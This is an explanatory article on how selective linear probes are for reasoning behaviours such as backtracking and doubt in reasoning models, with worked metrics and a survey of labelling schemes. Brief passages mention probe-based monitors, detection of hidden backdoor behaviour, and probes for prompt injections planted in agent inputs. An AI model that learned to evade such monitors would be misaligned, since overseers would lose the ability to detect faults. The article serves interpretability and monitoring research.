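# Selectivity of linear probes for reasoning behaviours in language models

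## What is a reasoning-behaviour probe, and what does it mean for one to be selective?

A reasoning-behaviour probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate what kind of step the model is taking as it works on a problem, such as deriving a result, expressing doubt, or switching approaches. Researchers use these probes to study what information a model represents while reasoning, to monitor the model, and to look for ways to change its behaviour by altering its internals. A probe is selective to the extent that it responds to the kind of step it is named for, rather than to something else that usually accompanies that step.

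### Traces, layers and activations

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called the reasoning trace, often at length, before they give an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and much of the probing literature uses "distilled" versions of R1, which are smaller open models that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five of these with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty, tested examples or backtracked. The paper defines backtracking as abandoning the current approach for an alternative.

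Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (48 in DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. Each layer has two such components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each token separately. Probing studies mostly use "activation" to mean the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

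An activation therefore encodes many things at once, including the current word, the subject of the problem, information that attention has brought over from earlier sentences, and a partial prediction of the next word. If a model has an internal signal that it is about to change its approach, that signal is one of many components summed in the activation.

### Building a probe

In an invented trace, a model works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It writes four sentences on the way to the answer, which is 20.

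| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, so the total is 25." | deduction |
| "I'm not certain the two counts can simply be added." | hedge |
| "Let me check them: 60 / 4 = 15 and 60 / 6 = 10, so both counts are right." | re-check |
| "Wait, adding them counts 12 and 24 twice, so I'll drop the sum and list the numbers instead." | change of approach |

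A person, or more often another language model, first labels the sentences. Venhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4o six labels with one-line definitions and had it label traces for 500 tasks; they report some false positives and false negatives. Published label lists differ, and the line between re-checking a step and changing approach needs particular care. The labelling prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, counts only the check itself as verification and counts a change of approach after a failed check as backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) similarly counts double-checking a step as verification if the model has not yet abandoned its path. By either standard, the third sentence is not backtracking, because the counts turned out right and the model did not abandon its approach.

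The next step is to reduce each sentence's many token activations at a given layer to one vector. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, averaged over all the tokens of the sentence at the model's last layer. The main alternative is to use the activation at the token just before the sentence, when the model is already computing how the sentence will begin. An average over the fourth sentence includes the activation at "Wait", so a probe can do well simply by recognising that word. A probe on the preceding token can't do this, though the activation there may well contain a strong prediction of "Wait". Venhoff and colleagues combined the two approaches, averaging over the preceding token and the labelled words, up to ten tokens. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that their most effective vector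 for inducing backtracking came from tokens roughly 13 to 8 places before the event, a window that usually covers the start of the previous sentence.

The probe itself is a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The probe "fires" when the score is above zero. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model alone. There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^(−score)) as the probability that the sentence belongs to the target category, and searches for the w and b that make the actual labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means needs no search:

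w = (mean of h over target sentences) − (mean of h over comparison sentences)

This is a cruder classifier because it ignores how the entries of h vary together. But it is popular, partly because researchers can add the same vector back into the model's activations during generation and see whether behaviour changes. This is called steering.

The choice of comparison group affects what a probe's direction captures. Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the mean over their whole dataset from the mean over backtracking passages, a common shortcut when matched counterexamples aren't available. The resulting direction picks up whatever distinguishes the average backtracking passage from the average passage, including doubt.

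Finally the probe has to face held-out material, meaning examples that played no part in training. Sentences from one trace share numbers, names and phrasing, so a random split by sentence puts near-copies of the test items into the training set. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by keeping each response whole, on one side of the split or the other. Their 20 responses came in pairs, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems, so keeping whole problems together would have been stricter. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) goes a good deal further on a logic task. Its 600 items instantiate 30 proof structures, and the probe trains on 29 of them and faces the thirtieth, in rotation. The choice of layer also happens inside the training portion, because trying every layer and reporting the best test score flatters a probe. (In that experiment the precaution changed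 the result by no more than 0.001, but nobody could have known so beforehand.)

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how rare the target is. It does depend on which negatives are in the test set, so a probe for backtracking can get a high AUROC without being selective if those negatives are easy to tell apart from backtracking.

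### A backtracking probe that fires on three sentences out of four

Suppose a probe trained to detect backtracking actually detects doubt about the current result. On the invented trace, it scores low on the deduction and high on the hedge, the re-check and the change of approach. Only the change of approach is backtracking, so the other two high scores are false positives.

Suppose the probe then scores 1,000 held-out sentences, of which 850 are plain steps such as deductions and recalled facts. The remaining 150 are split equally among the other three kinds, and the probe gives all 150 the same high score.

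| Sentence type | Number | Probe fires on | AUROC, changes of approach against this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 850 | none | 1.0 |
| Hedges | 50 | all | 0.5 |
| Re-checks | 50 | all | 0.5 |
| Changes of approach | 50 | all | – |

The probe's accuracy is 90%, since it classifies the 850 plain steps and the 50 changes of approach correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a probe that never fired would reach 95%. The pooled AUROC, with changes of approach against everything else and ties counting half, is 900/950, or about 0.95. That figure would make it look like a good backtracking probe in a paper, even though two thirds of its alarms are false and it distinguishes changes of approach from the two most similar categories no better than chance.

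Training does not necessarily fix this. If one entry of the activation equals 1 when doubt is present and 0 otherwise, it averages 1 over the changes of approach and 100/950, or about 0.11, over all other sentences. With the same mix in the training data, the difference of means gives this entry a weight of about 0.89, close to the 1 that a perfect backtracking entry would get. Logistic regression can learn to discount doubt if the activation contains a cleaner signal, but when hedges and re-checks are rare, doing so reduces the training loss only slightly.

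*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a related failure in real probes. The probes told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart with 100% balanced accuracy, but differences in task format fully explained this accuracy.

### Three questions under one word

"Selectivity" had a technical meaning in probing before anyone probed reasoning traces. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines it as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A small gap suggests that the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, in which case its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what the activations encode. The doubt-reading probe could have high control-task selectivity, because doubt is a real regularity in the imagined activations and a probe that relies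 on it doesn't need to memorise labels.

Category selectivity is how much more strongly the probe responds to its target category than to each rival category. The invented probe fails completely by this measure, but its accuracy and pooled AUROC don't show it. The discussion below focuses on category selectivity and covers the other two senses where they are relevant to it.

A probe may find a direction that the model does not use. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain leftover information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats linear probes as tests of whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention, such as removing the direction from the activations or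 steering along it.

In practice, how well a direction detects a behaviour can differ from how well it controls that behaviour. The vector of Ward and colleagues reliably makes a distilled Llama model backtrack when they add it to the activations, but it is a poor probe. It is active through much of an ordinary trace, and they found both backtracking when it was inactive and activity without backtracking. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) shows that linear probes can predict from the activations whether a final answer will be correct, but cautions that the direction they find may not be the best one to steer with. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, changed how often models backtracked by steering along a direction for confidence, but they note that this does not guarantee that the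 models rely on that direction to the same extent without steering.

### If the probe reads uncertainty

A lack of selectivity first undermines scientific claims about what a model represents. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the behaviours they studied are "mediated by linear directions", and they regard backtracking and uncertainty as fundamentally different mechanisms, although the vectors for the two showed a moderate positive similarity. If a backtracking vector mostly represented uncertainty, the claim about what the model represents would be wrong even if all the steering results replicated.

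Selectivity may matter less for a monitor that only has to flag trouble. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected hidden backdoor behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, using a direction derived from contrasts as generic as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. A backtracking monitor, however, has to identify a particular event, because someone will act on what it reports. If its probe detects doubt instead, the monitor will raise an alarm at every hedge and can miss a confident switch of method.

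A related experiment gives some idea of how much a probe can miss when it measures something other than what its user wants to know. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) applied a confidence probe they had trained on whether final answers were correct to incorrect traces from an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe missed 81% of the cases in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable, and 47% of those in which another attempt would have succeeded. No single probe they tested located the failing step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace. The percentages do not carry over to backtracking, because the experiment targeted failure, but the mismatch is the same.

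Steering with an unselective vector can make a model's answers worse. Across the three 32-billion-parameter models that Cheng and colleagues studied, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, so much of the reconsideration appears redundant. When the researchers steered the models gently towards higher confidence from the first token, responses became 8.4 to 20.0% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. On competition mathematics, Olmo 3 32B fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, though this figure is imprecise because the problem set was small. The researchers' explanation is that early steering makes the model overconfident at pivotal steps where backtracking would have helped. Delaying the steering until after the first 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. An engineer who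 thought the vector controlled only backtracking would expect fewer detours and no other effect, and would have no reason to check for overconfidence when the model gave wrong answers.

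## Are the behaviour categories distinct enough to be told apart?

Testing whether a probe separates backtracking from uncertainty requires labels that distinguish the two, and most published label lists do so only partly. Researchers wrote these lists for other purposes, such as steering a model or finding its most influential sentences, and each list is unclear about a different part of the distinction between doubting, re-checking and changing approach.

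### Where the lists divide a trace

Venhoff and colleagues developed their six labels by reading 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. The labels are initialization (restating the task), deduction, knowledge augmentation (recalling outside facts), example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. Doubt and changes of approach have separate labels, so researchers can at least ask which of the two a probe detects. But there is no label for re-checking, so the re-check in the invented trace, where the model confirms its two counts, would have to be labelled deduction, example testing or uncertainty estimation.

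The eight categories of Bogdan and colleagues are problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission. Self checking has its own category, but uncertainty management covers expressing confusion, re-evaluating, proposing alternative plans and backtracking. These labels can't be used to test whether a probe confuses backtracking with doubt, because a probe that fires on both counts as correct. One of the paper's main claims is that the most influential sentences are typically planning or backtracking sentences, but the measurements behind it are for uncertainty management as a whole, which makes up 14% of the sentences.

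*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of labels from mathematics education, where Alan Schoenfeld developed the original version from recordings of students thinking aloud as they solved problems. The current eight labels are Read, Analyze (inference without calculation), Plan, Implement (calculation), Explore (tentative ideas), Verify (judging a result or method), Monitor (brief interjections such as "Hmm") and Answer. There is no label for backtracking, and a single change of approach can span three labels. Under the guidebook for annotators, "Did I make a mistake?" counts as Verify, "Maybe there is another way" as Explore, and a firm announcement of the next step as Plan. The guidebook doesn't tie labels to single words. "Wait" alone is Monitor, but a sentence that begins with "Wait" can be Explore, Verify or Read,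 depending on what follows.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a narrower scheme, in which GPT-5 sorts reasoning steps into reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) and everything else. This scheme separates reflection from backtracking, which Venhoff and colleagues did not do, but it drops the label for doubt.

| List | Doubt | Re-check | Change of approach |
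|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | uncertainty estimation | no label of its own | backtracking |
| Bogdan and colleagues | uncertainty management | self checking | uncertainty management |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | Explore, Monitor or Verify | Verify | no label of its own |
| *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* | no label of its own | reflection | backtracking |

No list separates all three behaviours, so testing a backtracking probe against the other two requires combining lists or writing a new one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) calls taxonomies built by manual inspection inherently subjective and proposes discovering categories from the bottom up, with minimal overlap as a design goal. That may help with choosing categories, but one sentence can still express doubt and change course at the same time.

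*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) defines its categories by their observable role in the trace and does not claim that they match internal mechanisms. The other lists are probably best read the same way. Two behaviours can be easy to distinguish in the text even if the model represents them along one direction, and the reverse is possible too.

### How a sentence gets its label

A language model does most of the labelling in all three of the larger studies, but the procedures differ. Venhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4o a whole reasoning chain and had it copy out the text with label markers inserted. Their prompt defines backtracking in one line as the model deciding to change its approach. They also told GPT-4o to split any sentence that contained several behaviours, so part of a sentence can be labelled as recalled knowledge and the rest as deduction.

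Bogdan and colleagues split the trace into numbered sentences before GPT-4o labelled them. GPT-4o could give each sentence one or more tags, but the analysis then used a single category per sentence. If a sentence expresses doubt and then switches method, it is assigned to only one of those behaviours, and the examples of that behaviour then also contain the other.

Li, Fan and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models. GPT-5 received the sentences in batches, along with the guidebook, the problem, the full response and the labels it had already assigned. It had to give one label and a short reason for each sentence.

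In each of these procedures, the annotator can see the text that follows the sentence being labelled, so the label may depend on what the model did next. "Maybe I should list them instead" looks like backtracking if a list follows and like idle doubt if it doesn't, but the activation at that sentence may not determine which will happen.

### Some borderline lines

Venhoff and colleagues print a labelled trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works on a riddle about something that has cities, forests and rivers but no houses, trees or water (a map). About the cities, it writes, "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly", and GPT-4o labels the sentence "example testing". The label is defensible, since the model proposes a case and tries it against the clue. But the model also hedges and gives up the idea in the same sentence.

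The next line begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities", and GPT-4o labels it backtracking. In this line the model changes only its interpretation of one clue. It has already rejected the earlier idea, and it goes on to the forests using the same method as before. The line contains "Wait" and "perhaps", so a probe could learn to recognise it from those words without representing any change of approach.

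Later the model considers a deforested area, rejects that too, and adds, "That might be a stretch, though." GPT-4o labels this last sentence "uncertainty estimation". It serves much the same purpose as "that doesn't fit perfectly" in the earlier line, but here the judgement is a separate sentence and gets a separate label.

Another labelled trace in the paper, about drawing hearts from a deck of cards, has a clearer problem. The model starts to divide 52 by 6, gets an awkward decimal, and writes "but maybe I should compute it step by step". It then multiplies first and divides last. GPT-4o labels the sentence as uncertainty estimation, although the model has decided to change its approach, which is how the prompt defines backtracking. The change is small, and the definition doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count.

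In the riddle example, the labelled version contains sentences that are missing from the response printed above it, including the only one labelled as uncertainty. Perhaps the paper shows two different samples, or GPT-4o altered the text while copying it. If the annotator reproduces the trace, researchers need to check the copy against the original, because they must match each labelled passage to the tokens whose activations they will use.

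The labels of Bogdan and colleagues similarly do not consistently separate doubt from checking. In a trace that counts digits in page numbers, "Let me go through each step again" is labelled self checking. "Wait, but just to be thorough, let me check the hundreds place" also announces a re-check but is labelled uncertainty management. With labels like these, detecting the word "Wait" improves a probe's score for uncertainty management.

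### How well annotators agree

Venhoff and colleagues describe GPT-4o's labelling errors as occasional, and they leave validation by humans or by several models to future work. The Schoenfeld-based studies offer some idea of what such a validation might find. They report Cohen's kappa alongside raw accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label is much more common than the others. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), human and model annotators agreed on whether a trace contained any verification in 89% of 99 traces, but κ was only 0.65. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69% of the traces.

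Li, Fan and colleagues had people label every trace for nine problems, which they report as 7,067 sentences. GPT-5 matched the human label 86.3% of the time (κ = 0.83), and GPT-4.1 matched it 86.1% of the time. (The published confusion matrices add up to 7,799 sentences, and the reported accuracies fit that total if 7,067 counts only the sentences from reasoning models.) These figures measure how closely a model reproduces the human labels, not how often two people would agree on a borderline sentence.

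GPT-5's most frequent errors were labelling Analyze sentences as Implement (225 cases) and Verify sentences as Implement (89). The second error is understandable, since a re-check is often a calculation. An earlier study, *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), handled this by labelling both paragraphs and sentences, so a sentence could be a calculation inside a paragraph of verification. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped the paragraph level to simplify large-scale labelling.

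They regard the labels as reliable enough for their own analyses, which average over many sentences, and that seems fair. A probe for a single category is more exposed to errors in that category. From the confusion matrices one can work out how many of the human labels in each category the two models recovered:

| Human label | GPT-5 agrees | GPT-4.1 agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 73% | 87% |
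| Explore | 91% | 79% |
| Monitor | 72% | 92% |
| Verify | 87% | 68% |
| All eight categories | 86% | 86% |

The two annotators are equally good overall, but they differ considerably in which sentences they label as Verify. Of the 1,148 sentences that humans labelled Verify, GPT-4.1 labelled 151 as Analyze, 67 as Plan and 64 as Monitor. Researchers who compared the two models only on overall agreement would miss this difference, and their "verification" probes would learn from noticeably different examples depending on which model they chose.

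Instructions also make a large difference to how well a model's labels match people's. In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, people labelled 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 SAT mathematics problems. GPT-4o matched 48% of these labels without the guidebook or examples, and 61% with both. Venhoff and colleagues also used GPT-4o, with one-line definitions. Their labels are different, and some may be easier to assign, so the 48% figure doesn't apply directly to them, but it is a reason not to assume that errors are rare.

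A cheaper option is to train a small classifier to reproduce existing labels. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) does this with the eight Schoenfeld labels and reaches κ = 0.754 on 18,000 held-out sentences. The classifier takes as input only the sentence and the one before it, and its errors add to any errors in the labels it was trained on.

### What label errors do to a measured score

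Suppose an annotator labels 100 sentences that truly backtrack and 200 that truly express uncertainty, and swaps 10% of each group at random.

| | Labelled backtracking | Labelled uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Truly backtracking | 90 | 10 |
| Truly uncertainty | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 110 | 190 |

A perfect probe fires on all 100 true backtracking sentences and on nothing else. When scored against the annotator's labels, it fires on 90 of the 110 sentences labelled backtracking (0.82) and 10 of the 190 labelled uncertainty (0.05). Its AUROC for backtracking against uncertainty is therefore (1 + 0.82 − 0.05)/2, or about 0.88. The annotator's errors cause the entire shortfall from 1, but a reader who saw only the 0.88 would conclude that the probe was somewhat unselective.

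The ceiling is lower when backtracking is much rarer than uncertainty, because even a modest error rate on uncertainty sentences can then put many of them in the backtracking class. With 1,000 uncertainty sentences instead of 200, and the same 10% error rate, the annotator labels 190 sentences as backtracking, of which only 90 are real. The perfect probe now appears to detect 47% of backtracking.

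Random errors do less harm to training. In the example with 200 uncertainty sentences, the average activation of the group labelled backtracking is a mixture, with 82% of the weight on true backtracking, while the other group has 5%. Subtracting one from the other gives

w = (0.82 − 0.05) × (mean of true backtracking − mean of true uncertainty)

apart from sampling noise. The difference-of-means direction is about 23% shorter than it would be with perfect labels, but it points the same way.

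Systematic errors are worse, because a probe can learn them. The same 30 sentences could be mislabelled because the annotator labels a sentence backtracking exactly when it contains the word "Wait". The 110 sentences labelled backtracking would then include 20 expressions of uncertainty that contain "Wait", and the 190 labelled uncertainty would include 10 changes of approach that don't. A probe that detects only "Wait" would get a perfect score, because it would fire on all of the 110 and none of the 190, while a probe that really detects backtracking would still get 0.88. The borderline lines above suggest that GPT-4o's labels may contain errors of this kind, though a handful of examples can't show how common they are.

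In the published confusion matrices, 996 of the 1,249 sentences that GPT-5 labelled Verify had the same label from people. A probe that matched the human labels perfectly would therefore appear to detect only about 80% of verification when scored against GPT-5. The remedy is to use human labels for the test set, even if a model labels the training data, and to have more than one person label the sentences that could fit two or more categories.

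### Defining backtracking without words

Backtracking can also be defined by changes in the model's answer rather than by wording. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model with 3.5 billion parameters that writes no reasoning trace. It passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Because the model was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can decode its state after any pass into probabilities for the possible answers.

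The researchers gave the model 260 four-choice questions, each with the options in 25 different orders, and tracked the leading answer over 30 passes. An instance counts as backtracking if one answer leads for at least three consecutive passes, and a different answer later leads for at least three and is also the final answer. When the wrong options were plausible, 32% of instances counted as backtracking. The new answer was correct in 52% of the switches, so a switch is not necessarily a correction.

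This definition needs no annotator and can't depend on the word "Wait". But the threshold of three passes is somewhat arbitrary, and the 32% comes from one small model with an unusual design, so it is weak evidence of how often models backtrack in written traces. The definition also requires a leading answer at every step. For an ordinary reasoning model, researchers could estimate one by interrupting the trace. Bogdan and colleagues did this after each sentence, adding a phrase that makes the model immediately give its final answer and repeating the procedure 100 times. Applying Cui and Ye's rule to the most common answer would give a backtracking label that depends much less on wording.

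However, this label would mark changes of answer, which can occur far from changes of method, as in a trace that Bogdan and colleagues analyse in detail. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursues the answer 20, since each of the five digits takes four bits, and decides at sentence 12 to re-check this. At sentence 13 it changes method and begins to convert the number to decimal, but it reaches the correct answer, 19, only around sentence 41. Sentences 46 to 62 re-check and confirm both conversions. When the researchers resampled the rest of the trace from different points, they found that sentence 13 sharply raised the chance of a correct final answer, but forcing an immediate answer there did not reveal its importance. A label based on forced answers would therefore probably place the event well after the decision that a backtracking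 probe is supposed to detect.

Answer-based definitions also exclude most of what looks like reconsideration. *First Try Matters* (2025) used a language model to extract the candidate answers from each trace, and found that over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Many of these may be re-checks, but they would also include cases where the model solves the problem again by a different method and gets the same answer.

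A rule that compares answers as strings of text can also record a switch when the model's reasoning has not changed. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after a first answer led DeepSeek-R1 to fix only five failed answers, and all five fixes were to formatting. The rule would record these as five switches, so the answers need converting to a standard form first.

The mix of these behaviours varies between models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 94.8% of QwQ-32B's verified moral-reasoning traces relied on shallow reconsideration and 1.2% on self-correction, whereas 21.2% of Claude's relied on self-correction. A probe trained on one label for both behaviours could therefore learn mostly shallow reconsideration from one model and much more self-correction from another. A more useful test set would label separately whether each sentence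 changes the answer, changes the method, repeats an earlier step or expresses doubt, so that researchers could score the same probe against each label.

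## How is selectivity between categories measured?

The most useful result to report for a probe is how often it fires on each category in a held-out set of sentences, labelled to distinguish the target category from those it could be confused with. Single-number summaries are convenient, but most can look good even when the probe often mistakes one category for the target, as long as it separates the others easily.

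### Firing rates by category

Suppose an invented backtracking probe scores 10,000 held-out sentences, with these results:

| Category | Share of sentences | Firing rate | Sentences | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 5% | 0.80 | 500 | 400 |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Deduction | 40% | 0.02 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Other | 45% | 0.05 | 4,500 | 225 |

The probe fires on 605 of the 9,500 sentences that don't backtrack, a pooled false-positive rate of 6.4%. Only 400 of the 1,005 sentences it fires on are backtracking, so its precision (the share of detections that are correct) is 40%. Uncertainty makes up about a tenth of the sentences but half of the false positives.

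Precision also depends on the mix of sentences. On harder problems the model might express uncertainty in 30% of its sentences and make deductions in only 20%. With the same four firing rates, precision would drop to 26%, although nothing about the probe has changed. This is a good reason to publish the rates themselves, since readers can combine them with whatever mix they expect. (The rates can shift as well, if doubt on hard problems looks different from doubt on easy ones.)

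A simple index compares the target with one rival:

index = (target rate − rival rate) / (target rate + rival rate)

The index is 1 if the probe never fires on the rival, 0 if it fires equally often on both, and negative if it fires more often on the rival. In a test set with equal numbers of target and rival sentences, precision would be (1 + index)/2. For backtracking against uncertainty, the index is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.80 + 0.30), or 0.45, so about 73% of the probe's detections in such a set would be correct.

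The index ignores how often the probe fires overall, so a probe that fires on 8% of backtracking and 3% of uncertainty also gets 0.45, even though it misses 92% of backtracking. The index only makes sense for rates or other quantities that can't be negative. If the average raw scores are 1 for the target and −0.5 for the rival, the formula gives 3, and changing the constant b in the probe would change the result.

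### The worst rival and the average

When a probe has several rivals, there are several ways to calculate a single index for it. The unweighted average of the three rival rates is 0.12, which gives an index of 0.73. Weighting the rivals by frequency gives 0.85, and using only uncertainty, the worst rival, gives 0.45. All three describe the same probe correctly, but a paper that reported only one would leave a very different impression depending on which it chose.

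The averages are easy to inflate, even unintentionally, by adding categories that nobody would confuse with the target. If the label list had three more of these, such as restating the problem or giving the final answer, and the probe fired on 2% of each, the unweighted index would rise from 0.73 to 0.84, although the probe would be just as likely as before to mistake doubt for backtracking. The worst-rival index is harder to inflate this way and would stay at 0.45.

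The score against the worst rival isn't enough alone, though. A probe that fired on 30% of every rival category would also score 0.45 against its worst rival, but its precision would be about 12% instead of 40%. So it makes sense to report the worst-rival score beside the average, and to name the worst rival, because a probe that wrongly fires on uncertainty needs a different fix from one that wrongly fires on re-checking.

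Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured the gap between typical and difficult examples in image recognition. They trained probes for objects such as horses and cars on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. They then adapted the existing measure of worst-group accuracy, which scores a classifier on the group where it does worst. Their version replaces the background of each test image with a random one, so a horse probe can no longer rely on grass. The accuracy of standard logistic-regression probes fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. A backtracking probe might rely on doubt in the same way if doubt, like the background, usually accompanies the target and is easier to detect.

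### Comparing scores without a threshold

Unlike firing rates, pairwise AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the ordinary AUROC with negatives drawn from only one other category, such as uncertainty.

The pooled AUROC is exactly the average of the pairwise ones, weighted by each rival's share of the negatives:

pooled AUROC = Σ (share of rival r among the negatives) × (AUROC against r)

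This weighting is why the doubt-reading probe in the earlier example could reach 0.95 while failing completely on hedges and re-checks, which were only 100 of the 950 negatives. It also means that pooled AUROCs from two papers aren't comparable unless their negatives have a similar mix of categories.

A probe can have a good pairwise AUROC and still fire often on the rival category. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read. It compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the planted text. Across six open models, standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against the twins but flagged a median of 80% of them at the default threshold. The attacks usually scored higher than the twins,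 but most of the twins were also above the threshold. A monitor's users would care much more about the 80%, so both measures are worth reporting.

Behind the AUROC there is often a simpler quantity, the gap between the average scores of two categories measured in units of their spread:

d' = w·(μ_target − μ_rival) / √(wᵀΣw)

w is the probe's weights, μ_target and μ_rival are the mean activations of the two categories, and Σ is the covariance matrix of activations within a category, which records how much each entry of the activation vector varies and how the entries vary together. The numerator is the difference between the two categories' average scores. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score within one category, assumed to be the same for both.

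If the scores in both categories also follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, d' determines the AUROC. Take one random score from each category and subtract. The difference has mean w·(μ_target − μ_rival), and its variance is 2wᵀΣw because the two independent variances add. The probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A d' of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.50, a d' of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 3 gives 0.98. If the spreads differ, replacing the variance in the denominator with the average of the two variances keeps the relation exact.

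Unlike AUROC, d' doesn't flatten out when categories are well separated. Moving from a d' of 3 to 4 raises AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.998, but it can greatly change the false-alarm rate on a common category. Its weakness is that it assumes the scores have a particular distribution. If a backtracking probe gives half of the uncertainty sentences a very high score and the other half a very low one, a single mean and spread describe neither half. A histogram of each category's scores would show this, and AUROC can always be calculated without this assumption by counting pairs directly.

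### How the negatives in training shape the probe

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the choice of training negatives affects selectivity. Suppose the horizontal axis of the activation space measures doubt and the vertical axis measures how much a sentence revisits earlier work. Deductions have their mean at (0, 0), uncertainty sentences at (2, 0) and backtracking sentences at (2, 2). Within each category, activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

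If 80% of the negatives are deductions and 20% are uncertainty, their mean is (0.4, 0). The difference-of-means probe is

w = (2, 2) − (0.4, 0) = (1.6, 2)

The gap in average score against deduction is w·(2, 2) = 7.2. The standard deviation of the score is the length of w, about 2.56, so d' is 2.81 and the AUROC is 0.98. The gap against uncertainty is only w·(0, 2) = 4, so d' is 1.56 and the AUROC is 0.87. The pooled AUROC is 0.95 when the test set has the same 80/20 mix.

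If the negatives are only uncertainty sentences, w is (0, 2), so the probe gives doubt no weight and d' is 2 against both rival categories. The table shows these two cases and two others, all tested on the 80/20 mix.

| Training negatives | AUROC against deduction | AUROC against uncertainty | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction only | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 80% deduction, 20% uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
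| Half and half | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe in the last row has the lowest pooled AUROC but the best result against the worst rival. A researcher who selected probes by pooled AUROC would discard it. Most sentences in a trace are plain steps, so negatives drawn at random will resemble the first two rows more than the last.

A probe trained against only the most similar rival may fail to separate the target from other rivals. Suppose a fourth category, re-checks made without any doubt, has its mean at (0, 2). The probe trained on uncertainty alone gives re-checks the same average score as backtracking, so its AUROC against them is 0.5. The 80/20 probe, which still uses doubt, gets 0.81. If the training negatives are deductions, uncertainty and re-checks in equal numbers, the AUROC is 0.98 against deductions and 0.84 against each of the other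 two, and no linear probe in this space can exceed 0.84 against both at once. The training negatives should therefore include every rival that matters and give similar rivals more weight than their natural frequency, with the amount chosen using the rival that has the lowest AUROC on validation data.

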